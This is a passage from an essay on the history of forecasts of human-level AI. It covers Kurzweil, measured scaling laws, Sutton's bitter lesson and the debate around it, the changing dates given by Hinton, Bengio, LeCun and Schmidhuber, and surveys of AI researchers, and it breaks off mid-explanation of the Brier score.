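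An overall score of 24% or 42% is weak evidence about the 2029 forecast, because Kurzweil's accuracy varied by subject. One commenter, who had graded the earlier predictions and skimmed the ones for 2019, thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Kurzweil expected carbon-nanotube chips by 2019, and the industry still uses silicon. He also expected live captions, speech recognition and machine translation in everyday conversation. These would have seemed a stretch from the programs that existed in 1999, but they arrived a few years before the deadline. His forecast of human-level AI is also a prediction about software.

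Other forecasters' estimates have since moved closer to Kurzweil's. His 2024 book cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. Metaculus forecasters leaned towards the 2040s or 2050s when he was writing early drafts of the book, and by May 2022 their estimate had reached 2029. It later dropped as low as 2026, which he remarked put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

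## Measured learning curves and Sutton's bitter lesson, 2001–2026

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that more compute would bring better AI, and tried to predict when that compute would arrive. From about 2000, other researchers measured the improvement by training the same kind of program on increasing amounts of data, which takes more compute, and recording how fast its errors fell. None of them used the results to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Sutton later drew a general rule from the history of the field. He also gave dates, but did not calculate them from a learning curve.

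### More text or better algorithms

By 2001 researchers could find hundreds of billions of words of text online, but they still compared language programs after training them on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained several learning methods on up to a billion words. Each program had to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Training examples usually cost money because somebody has to mark the right answers, but these were free because published text almost always contains the right word. The programs were still improving at a billion words. Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its spending between designing algorithms and collecting text.

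Eight years later, three Google researchers made a broader case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They argued that problems involving people, such as understanding language, have no neat formula like F = ma in physics. They wanted researchers to accept the complexity and build models from the noisy, unlabelled data that people produce anyway. Linguists had long used the Brown Corpus, a carefully compiled collection of a million English words. In 2006 Google released counts of every sequence of up to five words in a trillion words taken from web pages. Halevy and colleagues admitted that the web text was in some ways a step backwards, because it was full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences, but they thought that having a million times as much of it mattered more.

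Both papers advised researchers on where to put their effort, but neither gave a rule for predicting how much a given amount of extra data would help.

### Error as a power of data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu supplied such a rule in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or letter of a text), image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained some of the best neural networks of the time on a small slice of the data, then roughly doubled the slice repeatedly until it was hundreds of times its original size. At each step they searched for the network size that did best on examples the network had not seen. The experiments used about fifty years of graphics-processor time.

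In every task the error followed the same kind of curve:

ε(m) ≈ α × m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls as m grows.

The error halves when the amount of data m grows by a factor k such that k^β = ½, so k = 2^(1/|β|). For speech recognition, β was about −0.299, so k is 2^3.34, or about ten. As a made-up example, suppose a system trained on 1,000 hours of speech gets 10% of characters wrong. Cutting the error to 5% would take about 10,000 hours, most of the 11,940 hours that Baidu had, and cutting it to 2.5% would take about 100,000 hours.

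| Task | Measure of error | β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong labels | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling, letters | loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, words | loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5, at which halving the error takes four times the data, or −1, at which it takes twice the data. Real tasks needed much more, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why each task had its particular exponent.

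The figures for language look worse than they are. Loss measures, on a logarithmic scale, how little probability a model gave to the word that came next, so halving it is a large improvement, roughly the difference between guessing among 100 equally likely words and guessing among ten. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict a writer's next word perfectly. A more realistic goal is a cut of 14%, which takes ten times as much text.

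Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers can predict the gains from more data and compute, whereas better network designs depend on "unreliable epiphany". A new design lowered the curve but did not change its slope. Two quite different networks for modelling words had almost the same exponent, as did two for recognising speech. They took this as a reason to keep building faster computers, and suggested that hardware makers use the curves to predict how much each new generation of chips would improve accuracy. They had already run out of memory on their largest networks, and their longest training runs had taken six weeks.

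Their results for image classification show how such a prediction would work. The best network size grew as the amount of training data to the power 0.573. Halving the error takes about nine times as many images, which need a network about 3.6 times as large. If training compute rises in proportion to both, it must increase about 34 times, or five doublings. If the compute that a fixed budget buys doubles every eighteen months, a laboratory would wait seven or eight years for that increase.

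This resembles Moravec's method, except that the link between hardware and performance is measured rather than assumed. However, performance here means the share of photographs that a program labels wrongly. Nobody in 2017 knew how low a language model's loss had to go before it could do an accountant's work, or whether any loss would be low enough. Hestness and colleagues did not discuss human-level AI. They expected each curve to flatten eventually, at the level of error that no amount of data can remove, though none of their real tasks had reached it.

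Later work mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists several studies that found power laws in vision and language, including one by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. A 2017 Google study of image classification instead found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay dated 13 March, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", mainly because the price of compute keeps falling. He argued that researchers usually work as if their computers will never get faster, in which case they can improve a program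 only by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to use it well.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in an American government competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers had programmed computers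 to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features did much better.

Sutton identified search and learning as two methods that seem able to use any amount of compute. In search, a program examines many possibilities, such as sequences of moves. In learning, it adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own actions. Moravec had asked for computing power and expected people to write most of the programs that used it. Sutton also had a view about which programs should use it, and advised researchers to build machines that can make discoveries rather than build in what researchers have already discovered.

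Most of the essay is about the past, and its historical examples have the same weakness that Hanson found in Moravec's in 1998. Chess, Go, speech and vision are all problems where compute was obviously in short supply. Sutton did not list the problems where built-in knowledge had kept its lead, so the essay cannot show how often the pattern holds.

"The Bitter Lesson" implies less about the future than many readers have assumed. It implies that if compute keeps getting cheaper and some general method can use it, that method will overtake rivals that rely on human knowledge. It doesn't estimate how much compute human-level AI needs, claim that the methods of 2019 are good enough to reach it, or give a date, so a reader could fully agree with it and still expect human-level AI in 2150.

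### Structure, data and energy

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that Sutton had counted only one kind of human ingenuity. The networks that had come to dominate image classification were convolutional, meaning that people had designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks wrote that a network would need many orders of magnitude more compute to learn this for itself. People also chose the architecture and training procedure for nearly every problem. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI had succeeded without human knowledge, when that knowledge had moved into the design of the networks and their training.

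Sutton had anticipated some of this, writing that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Beren (2020) went further in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that most advances had come from inventing new structures that could use more compute. No amount of compute would let a plain 1990s network classify the photographs in ImageNet, the standard test collection. Older recurrent networks were also far worse at modelling language than the newer transformers, even with much more compute and data.

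The Baidu measurements partly support both sides. Better designs did not change the slope of the curves, which favours Sutton. But when a curve is nearly flat, a small improvement in design lowers the loss as much as a large increase in data would. Changing the training algorithm for the letter-by-letter language models lowered their loss by about 5%. Given the slope of their curve, getting the same gain from data alone would have taken about 1.7 times as much text.

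In August 2026, Sutton clarified on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided that these scale with computation. This answers Beren, but it makes the lesson less useful for prediction, because people can usually tell which algorithms scale only after somebody has scaled them.

The physical sciences provide some counterexamples. Notes by Michael Nielsen quote the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge of the subject is weak. That seems right and fits Sutton's four cases, because physicists can write down a symmetry exactly,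 but nobody has written down exactly what makes something a picture of a cat.

Several critics said that Sutton had left out data. Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Tens of millions of training pictures had not taught the network how the colour of an object relates to the colour of pixels in a camera. Larger training sets might, but people would have to collect and label the pictures, which Brooks considered another way of building in knowledge. Floris den Hengst wrote that good data might matter as much as compute or more, and that it may be in limited supply for some tasks. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 that a model needs little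 built-in human knowledge when data are plentiful, but has to rely on it when data are scarce.

Welling's version is the most useful of these because it identifies when the lesson should hold, which is when data is plentiful. Go programs can generate as many games as they need by playing themselves, and language models could train on text from the internet. A robot that has to learn from its own falls has much less data, so built-in knowledge should keep its advantage longer in robotics.

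Brooks's last objections were about chip progress, energy and money. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects reported the doubling time for a chip's computation was moving from one year towards twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, which he thought was an unsustainable way to make progress. One reader pointed out that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while machines train in hours or days, so the total energy might be similar. At those wattages, a brain uses as much energy in 10,000 hours as the car's computers use in 80. Brooks replied that 10,000 hours is what it takes to become an expert, and that children pick up many concepts in seconds that some deep-learning systems need millions of examples to learn.

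Brooks was right that training would move out of reach of universities, but his worry about hardware has been a poor forecast so far. A dollar still buys more compute on each new generation of AI chips, and companies have increased their spending even faster. His argument about total cost is compatible with Sutton's claim about which methods perform best in the end, because a method can outperform its rivals while costing more.

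### Sutton's dates

Sutton had put dates on human-level AI some years before he wrote the essay. The slides of his talk *Creating Human-level AI* define it as the point when people understand intelligence well enough "to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". He wrote that nobody knows when this will happen, and then offered an educated guess:

| Outcome | Sutton's probability |
|---|---|
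| human-level AI by 2030 | 25% |
| human-level AI by 2040 | 50% |
| never | 10% |

Sutton probably presented the slides in January 2015 at a meeting of AI researchers held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The audience there included many of the best-known risk thinkers. The slides are undated, but they include a chart that runs to 2014, and the institute hosts them on its website. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the institute published the speakers' slides after the meeting.

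Moravec's 1998 graph comes directly after the probabilities, with the caption that computer power per $1,000 doubles every eighteen months. Sutton did not show how he got from the graph to the dates, so they are best read as a judgement he made with the trend in mind. Sutton did not share the worries of the risk thinkers, but around 2015 his median date for human-level AI was 2040, twelve years earlier than the median of 2052 that Cotra, one of their most careful forecasters, reached in 2020 with a far more elaborate model. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because Cotra was estimating when somebody could afford a particular training run.

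The slides also contain an early version of the bitter lesson, using natural language as an example where the essay used speech recognition. Sutton contrasted designing an AI to work the way people think they think with designing only general principles and leaving compute and data "to determine the rest". He told Sequoia Capital that the essay was "a long time coming" and came at least as much from his years of watching symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, as from anything happening in 2019.

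In the slides, Sutton extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and projected that a computer would be world champion in 2025. The programs had improved steadily since about 2006, when they began choosing moves by playing out large numbers of sampled games. AlphaGo's victory came in 2016, about nine years earlier than projected. Its developers, led by Sutton's former student David Silver, had added deep neural networks to the search. AlphaGo thus beat a trend measured for search by adding learning, the other method Sutton recommended.

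In *The Future of AI* (2016), the abstract of a talk at the University of British Columbia, Sutton wrote that superintelligent machines "are not imminent, but they may well occur within our lifetimes". In March 2025, just after he and Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* reported that he still put the chance of such machines at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

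In 2025 Sutton repeated his 2015 figures, including a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030. With less time left, the same figure implied a higher chance per year, nearly 6% over the five years from 2025 compared with about 2% over the fifteen years from 2015. By keeping the date fixed, Sutton implied that he had seen enough progress to make up for the years in which human-level AI had not arrived. Even so, he did not move the date earlier during the decade in which language models appeared.

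### Whether language models are a case of the lesson

Many people in the industry read *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for training ever larger language models. Samuel Albanie, who works on testing AI models, goes further in his letter of 30 December 2025 (dated in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything*, 2026). He calls the idea that compute drives progress the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it from Moravec's 1976 essay and 1998 paper to Sutton. He thinks engineers accept the idea only after they see scale win in a field they know well, and that many senior ones did in 2025. He quotes Moravec's claim that AI keeps pace with hardware, and infers from the computers now on order that progress is not about to level off.

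Moravec did influence Sutton, whose slides include Moravec's graph. Albanie writes that scaled-up search and learning beat hand-made designs "every time", but Sutton claimed only that they win in the long run. Sutton also does not think that language models are a clear example of his rule.

In April 2025 Sutton and Silver published an essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The Decoder reported that they called for AI that learns by acting in the world and observing the results, instead of recombining what people already know. Five months later, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more human text makes them better, which feels good to their developers, just as adding rules felt good to chess programmers. He expected systems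 that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, and said that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

Sutton's reasons go beyond the supply of text. He follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what the world will do in response, so its ordinary use can provide no signal that it was wrong.

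Patel replied that a model trained on text could serve as a starting point, because it gets some answers right and developers can then train it by trial and error, rewarding the right answers. Systems built this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas it has to discover the consequences of acting in the physical world. He accepted that nothing in principle stops researchers from starting with human knowledge, but said that in practice they get "locked into the human knowledge approach" and then lose to methods that scale.

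Go is the best precedent for Sutton's prediction. The first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and a later version, AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself and became stronger. But Go has exact rules, and each game a program plays against itself has a clear result within minutes. Most useful work has neither exact rules nor such quick, clear results. Text may therefore be a more valuable starting point for general AI than human games were for Go, and Patel's position seems to me at least as plausible as Sutton's on the evidence from Go alone.

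In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers, who studies language technology, observes that Sutton warns researchers against building their knowledge into systems but does not mention the knowledge in training data. She argues that only people can supply high-quality data for language models. In a talk, Rogers (2026) asked why scaling needs more data as well as more compute if compute is the solution. This is close to Brooks's 2019 complaint that human work had moved elsewhere. The difference is that most people who wrote the text on the internet were not trying to teach a machine, so their knowledge was almost free.

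By August 2026 Sutton had settled on calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They let developers use an enormous amount of compute, but he expects the limits of human text to hold them back eventually. He told Sequoia Capital that the industry's remedy, training on program-generated synthetic data, was "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulators. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, answered that teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match real roads.

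Sutton and Javed's main complaint in the podcast was that a language model stops learning when its developer releases it. Javed didn't object to any amount of training before release. This criticism is narrower than the one Sutton had made to Patel, that language models start "in the wrong place". Javed acknowledged that the coding company Cursor already updates one of its models from its users' behaviour, though only in large batches. Updating a model from one example at a time tends to destroy what it already knows, and he and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build algorithms that avoid this. Javed expects they will have to train a new model from scratch.

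According to galtay's notes on one of Sutton's 2025 talks, he now thinks inadequate learning algorithms are the biggest bottleneck. That puts him closer to McCarthy, who believed AI lacked ideas, than the reputation of his essay would suggest. He also told Sequoia Capital that neural networks' skill with language had been "totally unanticipated". His rule favoured methods of that kind, but it did not enable him to predict that neural networks would work for language, or when.

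Sutton still reasons from the price of compute when he discusses the future. Oak Lab's target is a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed said this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thought it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him with the rate from his old slides, a doubling every eighteen months. That rate gives a hundredfold gain in ten years, so the target is plausible if such a model could run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thought the right algorithm could already run it on less, but nobody has written that algorithm yet.

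## What the pioneers of deep learning expected, 1986–2026

Sutton did not anticipate how well neural networks would handle language. The people who had built such networks since the 1980s might seem better placed to anticipate it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a laboratory in Switzerland, and his students developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for speech and text that Google, Apple and Facebook were using by 2017.

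People who praise these pioneers' foresight often treat three separate beliefs as one: that neural networks would work, that larger networks with more compute would work much better, and that human-level AI would arrive soon. In 2015, Hinton held the first two but thought human-level AI was half a century away.

### Belief in the method and belief in scale

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in Nature. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed, then changes every connection slightly to reduce the error. They showed that a network could form useful internal representations this way. They thought the brain probably did not learn like this, and ended the paper by recommending a search for more biologically plausible methods.

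A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) recalled that computers of the 1980s could simulate only a few hundred model neurons, with one layer between input and output. How much a bigger and deeper network would improve was "the big question back then". A profile of Hinton, the National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026), describes him as believing in the 1970s and 1980s that intelligence might emerge from "enormous networks", but the wording is the interviewer's and dates from after enormous networks had succeeded.

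Bengio and LeCun argued for deep networks in a 2007 chapter, *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*. They wrote that the most popular rival methods were fundamentally limited on complex tasks, and that researchers should look for algorithms that learn with very little built-in knowledge. Sutton gave similar advice in 2019.

The clearest evidence that Hinton believed in scale is from 2012, when he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, an image classifier that easily beat previous records. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, and wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun wrote in Nature that deep learning would have many more successes because it could "take advantage of increases in the amount of available computation and data".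 They also thought that major progress would need systems that combined deep learning with complex reasoning.

How much credit the pioneers deserve for the method is debatable. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* praises them for persisting through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, but says they chose neural networks for a poor reason, their resemblance to the brain. It argues that networks probably succeed because they can represent things in very many dimensions. A commenter replied that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable, which seems a good reason.

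Hinton believed in scale but did not expect human-level AI soon. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* quotes him as expecting it "no sooner than 2070". He was too optimistic about radiology, however. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later.

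### Schmidhuber's forecasts from the price of computing

Schmidhuber is the only one of the four who forecast in Moravec's manner, by extending a hardware trend to the power of a brain. In a 2006 talk, published as *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) wrote that supercomputers had about 1% of a brain's raw computing power and that computers became roughly a thousand times faster each decade. By 2031 they would be at least a million times faster:

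1% of a brain × 1,000,000 = 10,000 brains

He called this a trivial prediction, since it only continued a trend. He was convinced that software would keep up, and expected fairly general problem-solvers that surpassed "most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest". His reasons were recent progress in learning algorithms and a new mathematical theory of ideal problem-solvers, though nobody could yet run such solvers in practice.

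Schmidhuber paired the hardware trend with a historical pattern of ever faster revolutions. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he expected these revolutions to converge between 2030 and 2040, when single machines would approach the computing power of all human brains combined. In the talk, he listed turning points from the first modern humans leaving Africa to the World Wide Web, with each interval half as long as the one before, and found that they converged around 2040.

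Schmidhuber himself then gave two reasons to doubt this pattern. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the event, so he might be picking out history that suited him. People may also give equal memory to successively longer stretches of the past, which would make important events always seem to crowd towards the present.

By 2015 he had lowered his assumed rate of hardware progress from a thousandfold per decade to a hundredfold, or tenfold every five years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) finds a tenfold gain every five years since the 1940s for instructions per second per dollar. For floating-point operations, it finds that a tenfold gain took about 7.7 years and that progress was even slower in the years just before 2015.

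In an essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), Schmidhuber applied the new rate, a tenfold gain every five years, to the size of neural networks. The largest LSTMs had about a billion connections, and the human cortex has more than 100,000 billion. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes five tenfold gains, so he expected fairly cheap networks the size of the cortex in 25 years. In a BCG interview that year, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the date as 2041. At 7.7 years per tenfold gain, the five gains would take about 38 years.

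Like Kurzweil, Schmidhuber kept much the same forecast date even though his estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely. The fastest supercomputer of 2006 performed about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so calling it 1% of a brain implies about 3 × 10^16 for a whole brain. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from about 2011, he called "a few trillion instructions per second" roughly comparable to a brain, a figure some 10,000 times lower. In 2017 he wrote that ten billion brains together probably could not exceed 10^30 operations per second, or 10^20 each.

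Schmidhuber more accurately predicted what larger networks would do. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* records him saying in March 2015 that networks with a billion connections would "soon" have a trillion at the same price. He thought that many tasks in language, speech and video would "perhaps soon become trivial" as a result. He expected the advance to look bigger to people who cared about applications than to scientists, because many of the basic methods already existed. He cited a 2011 image recognition contest in which his team used algorithms at least twenty years old to beat humans.

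Hinton was right about language, though most of the progress came from a different kind of network, the transformer. Networks also grew faster than his price trend implied, because companies were willing to pay far more for each one. At constant cost, a thousandfold increase would have taken fifteen years, until about 2030, but in 2023 Hinton put the networks behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion connections.

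Schmidhuber did not think scale alone was enough. He wrote in 2017 that an LSTM trained on examples from a teacher could not become a true AI, which would have to invent its own goals and experiments. He expected a machine as clever as a small animal "within not so many years", then monkey-level AI, with human-level AI perhaps soon after. When asked on Reddit about the next ten years, he skipped the question as too difficult. He forecast that in 2035 a small portable device would have the power of a human brain, but said he had no idea what would follow.

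One reader of the 2011 interview suggested a reason to discount such confidence, which is that researchers who work on general AI tend to think their own approach has a good chance and that nobody else will succeed soon if it fails. On this view, their forecasts cluster within their own careers. This fits Schmidhuber, who thought a machine would probably improve itself to superhuman level within a few decades, mainly because his own group's work seemed close to achieving it.

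Schmidhuber's position has changed little. In September 2022, Malinga (2022) reported in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI* that he expected devices with the power of a brain very soon, and machines to match all human brains combined fifty years later. That assumes a tenfold gain in compute every five years, which over fifty years multiplies to ten billion, roughly the number of people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) wrote that cheap compute has made self-improving software practical, but that full self-improvement also needs machines that improve their own hardware. The same month he joined the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and said in its *The Next Frontier* (2026) that the future of intelligence was "not just language" but machines that act in the physical world.

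### Hinton and Bengio change their dates

Hinton publicly shortened his forecast in spring 2023. In March he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google, and quoted him giving his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or even longer. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". He later told The Spectator that machines might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years".

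Much of Hinton's explanation was about the brain. According to Fortune (2023), he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the trillion or fewer in the technology behind ChatGPT. He said GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do. He had spent much of his career expecting to improve AI by making it more like the brain, and in 2022 he had been working on a learning method closer to what brains might use. A commenter on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* cites an interview in which Hinton said this work had convinced him that backpropagation was better. Using ChatGPT added to his worry, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023).

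Hinton's reasoning supports Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec's and Schmidhuber's use of the brain as a hardware target. If a network with a hundredth of the connections can know more than a person, the hardware requirement may be much lower and the date much nearer. But the comparison covers only knowledge, and GPT-4 had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. In 2023 it still failed at many things that people with ordinary knowledge do easily. Hinton therefore had a good reason to shorten his forecast, but he had no way to calculate a new one.

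Bengio had expected progress to need new ideas. In a lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019, he disagreed with the opinion that it might be enough to take existing methods and "just get a bigger brain". He argued that current networks were good at quick, intuitive judgements, but that researchers still had to find out how to make them reason slowly and deliberately. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after systems such as ChatGPT surprised them, they believed it could come within a few years or decades.

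Hinton's range was shorter than Bengio's, but both revised their forecasts for the same reason. They already believed in larger networks but had not expected them to become so good at language so early. Hardware trends played no part in either revision.

Hinton sounded more urgent still in 2026. In an interview on 6 October he said regulators might have only a year or two to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He also described discussing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiment and returned results in minutes instead of the usual week. In June, Fortune (2026) gave his estimate of the risk of extinction as 10% to 20% within thirty years. In October he told the BBC that 10% within ten years was not unreasonable, according to Benčić's *Čuveni nobelovac* (2026). The two estimates are compatible, but together they put much of the risk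 in the first decade. In November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than people had expected, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

Bengio has moved in the same direction. Fortune reports that he warns AI could outsmart people and take over, and feels guilty about helping to invent deep learning. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI without goals of its own.

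### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun and Hinton disagree more about how human-level AI will come than about when. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argued that scaling up language models would not be enough. He thought that to plan, a machine needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of its actions. A language model, by contrast, predicts the next word. He wrote that predicting every detail of a video this way is hopeless because most details are unpredictable, so a machine should learn to predict an abstract summary of what happens next.

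He supported this with a calculation in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have some two million fibres that each carry perhaps ten bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

The largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, roughly fifty times less data than a young child takes in through vision. LeCun concluded that no machine would reach human level from text alone. Moravec had similarly argued that anyone who thought old computers were fast enough had forgotten about sensing. However, raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. Neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind learn to reason well with much less data.

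He also argues that errors accumulate. Suppose each word a model writes has a 1% chance of taking its answer irretrievably off course. After 100 words the answer would still be on course 37% of the time, and after 1,000 words almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Newer models often notice their errors and go back, and they finish tasks that take a skilled person a day.

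LeCun's specific predictions about language models have done worse than his general doubts. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that a phone moves when someone pushes the table it is lying on, because nobody writes such things down. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would fail. A year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. Its success doesn't refute his general doubts, since a model can describe a moving table without being able to steer a robot around one.

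Yann LeCun said in October 2024 that systems with world models and human-level ability might take a decade. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. The strongest systems at the end of 2026 are still built around language models, though his prediction runs to 2030. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build world models. His approach now has a good deal in common with Sutton's and Schmidhuber's.

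| Year | Who | Belief | What he wrote or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hinton | method | networks can learn useful internal representations |
| 2006 | Schmidhuber | date | machines surpass most people in many commercial domains by 2031; revolutions converge around 2040 |
| 2007 | Bengio, LeCun | method | popular rivals are "fundamentally limited" on complex tasks |
| 2012 | Hinton | scale | better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" |
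| 2015 | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun | scale | deep learning can use more "computation and data" |
| 2015 | Schmidhuber | scale | a billion connections; "soon that will be a trillion, at the same price" |
| 2015 | Hinton | date | human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" |
| 2017 | Schmidhuber | date | cheap networks the size of the cortex in 25 years |
| 2019 | Bengio | scale | not enough to "just get a bigger brain" |
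| 2022 | LeCun | scale | larger language models will not reach human level |
| 2023 | Hinton | date | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" |
| 2023 | Bengio | date | within a few years or decades |
| 2024 | LeCun | date | perhaps a decade |
| 2026 | Hinton | date | perhaps a year or two left to prepare |

### What the wider field expected

Surveys show how unusual these dates were. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. She asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. When she asked nearly the same question about occupations instead of tasks, the median answer was 2138.

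Respondents were inconsistent about a single question. Those who gave the year by which the event had a 50% chance of happening typically chose one forty years away, while those who gave the probability that it would happen within forty years typically said 30%. Most respondents worked on narrow technical problems and may never have thought about the question before.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and she and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

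| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved in the six years that included GPT-3's release, then moved thirteen years closer in the year after ChatGPT's. As a group, the researchers changed their minds at the same time as Hinton and Bengio, and apparently for the same reason.

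The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and winning at poker. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI had publicly reached. The survey counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could manage it within a year of trying, so he allowed a year for that work and graded forecasts for only the first five and a half of the six and a half years since the survey. The experts' probabilities added up to about nine milestones, and he judged that AI had reached ten.

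He then calculated a Brier score, the standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

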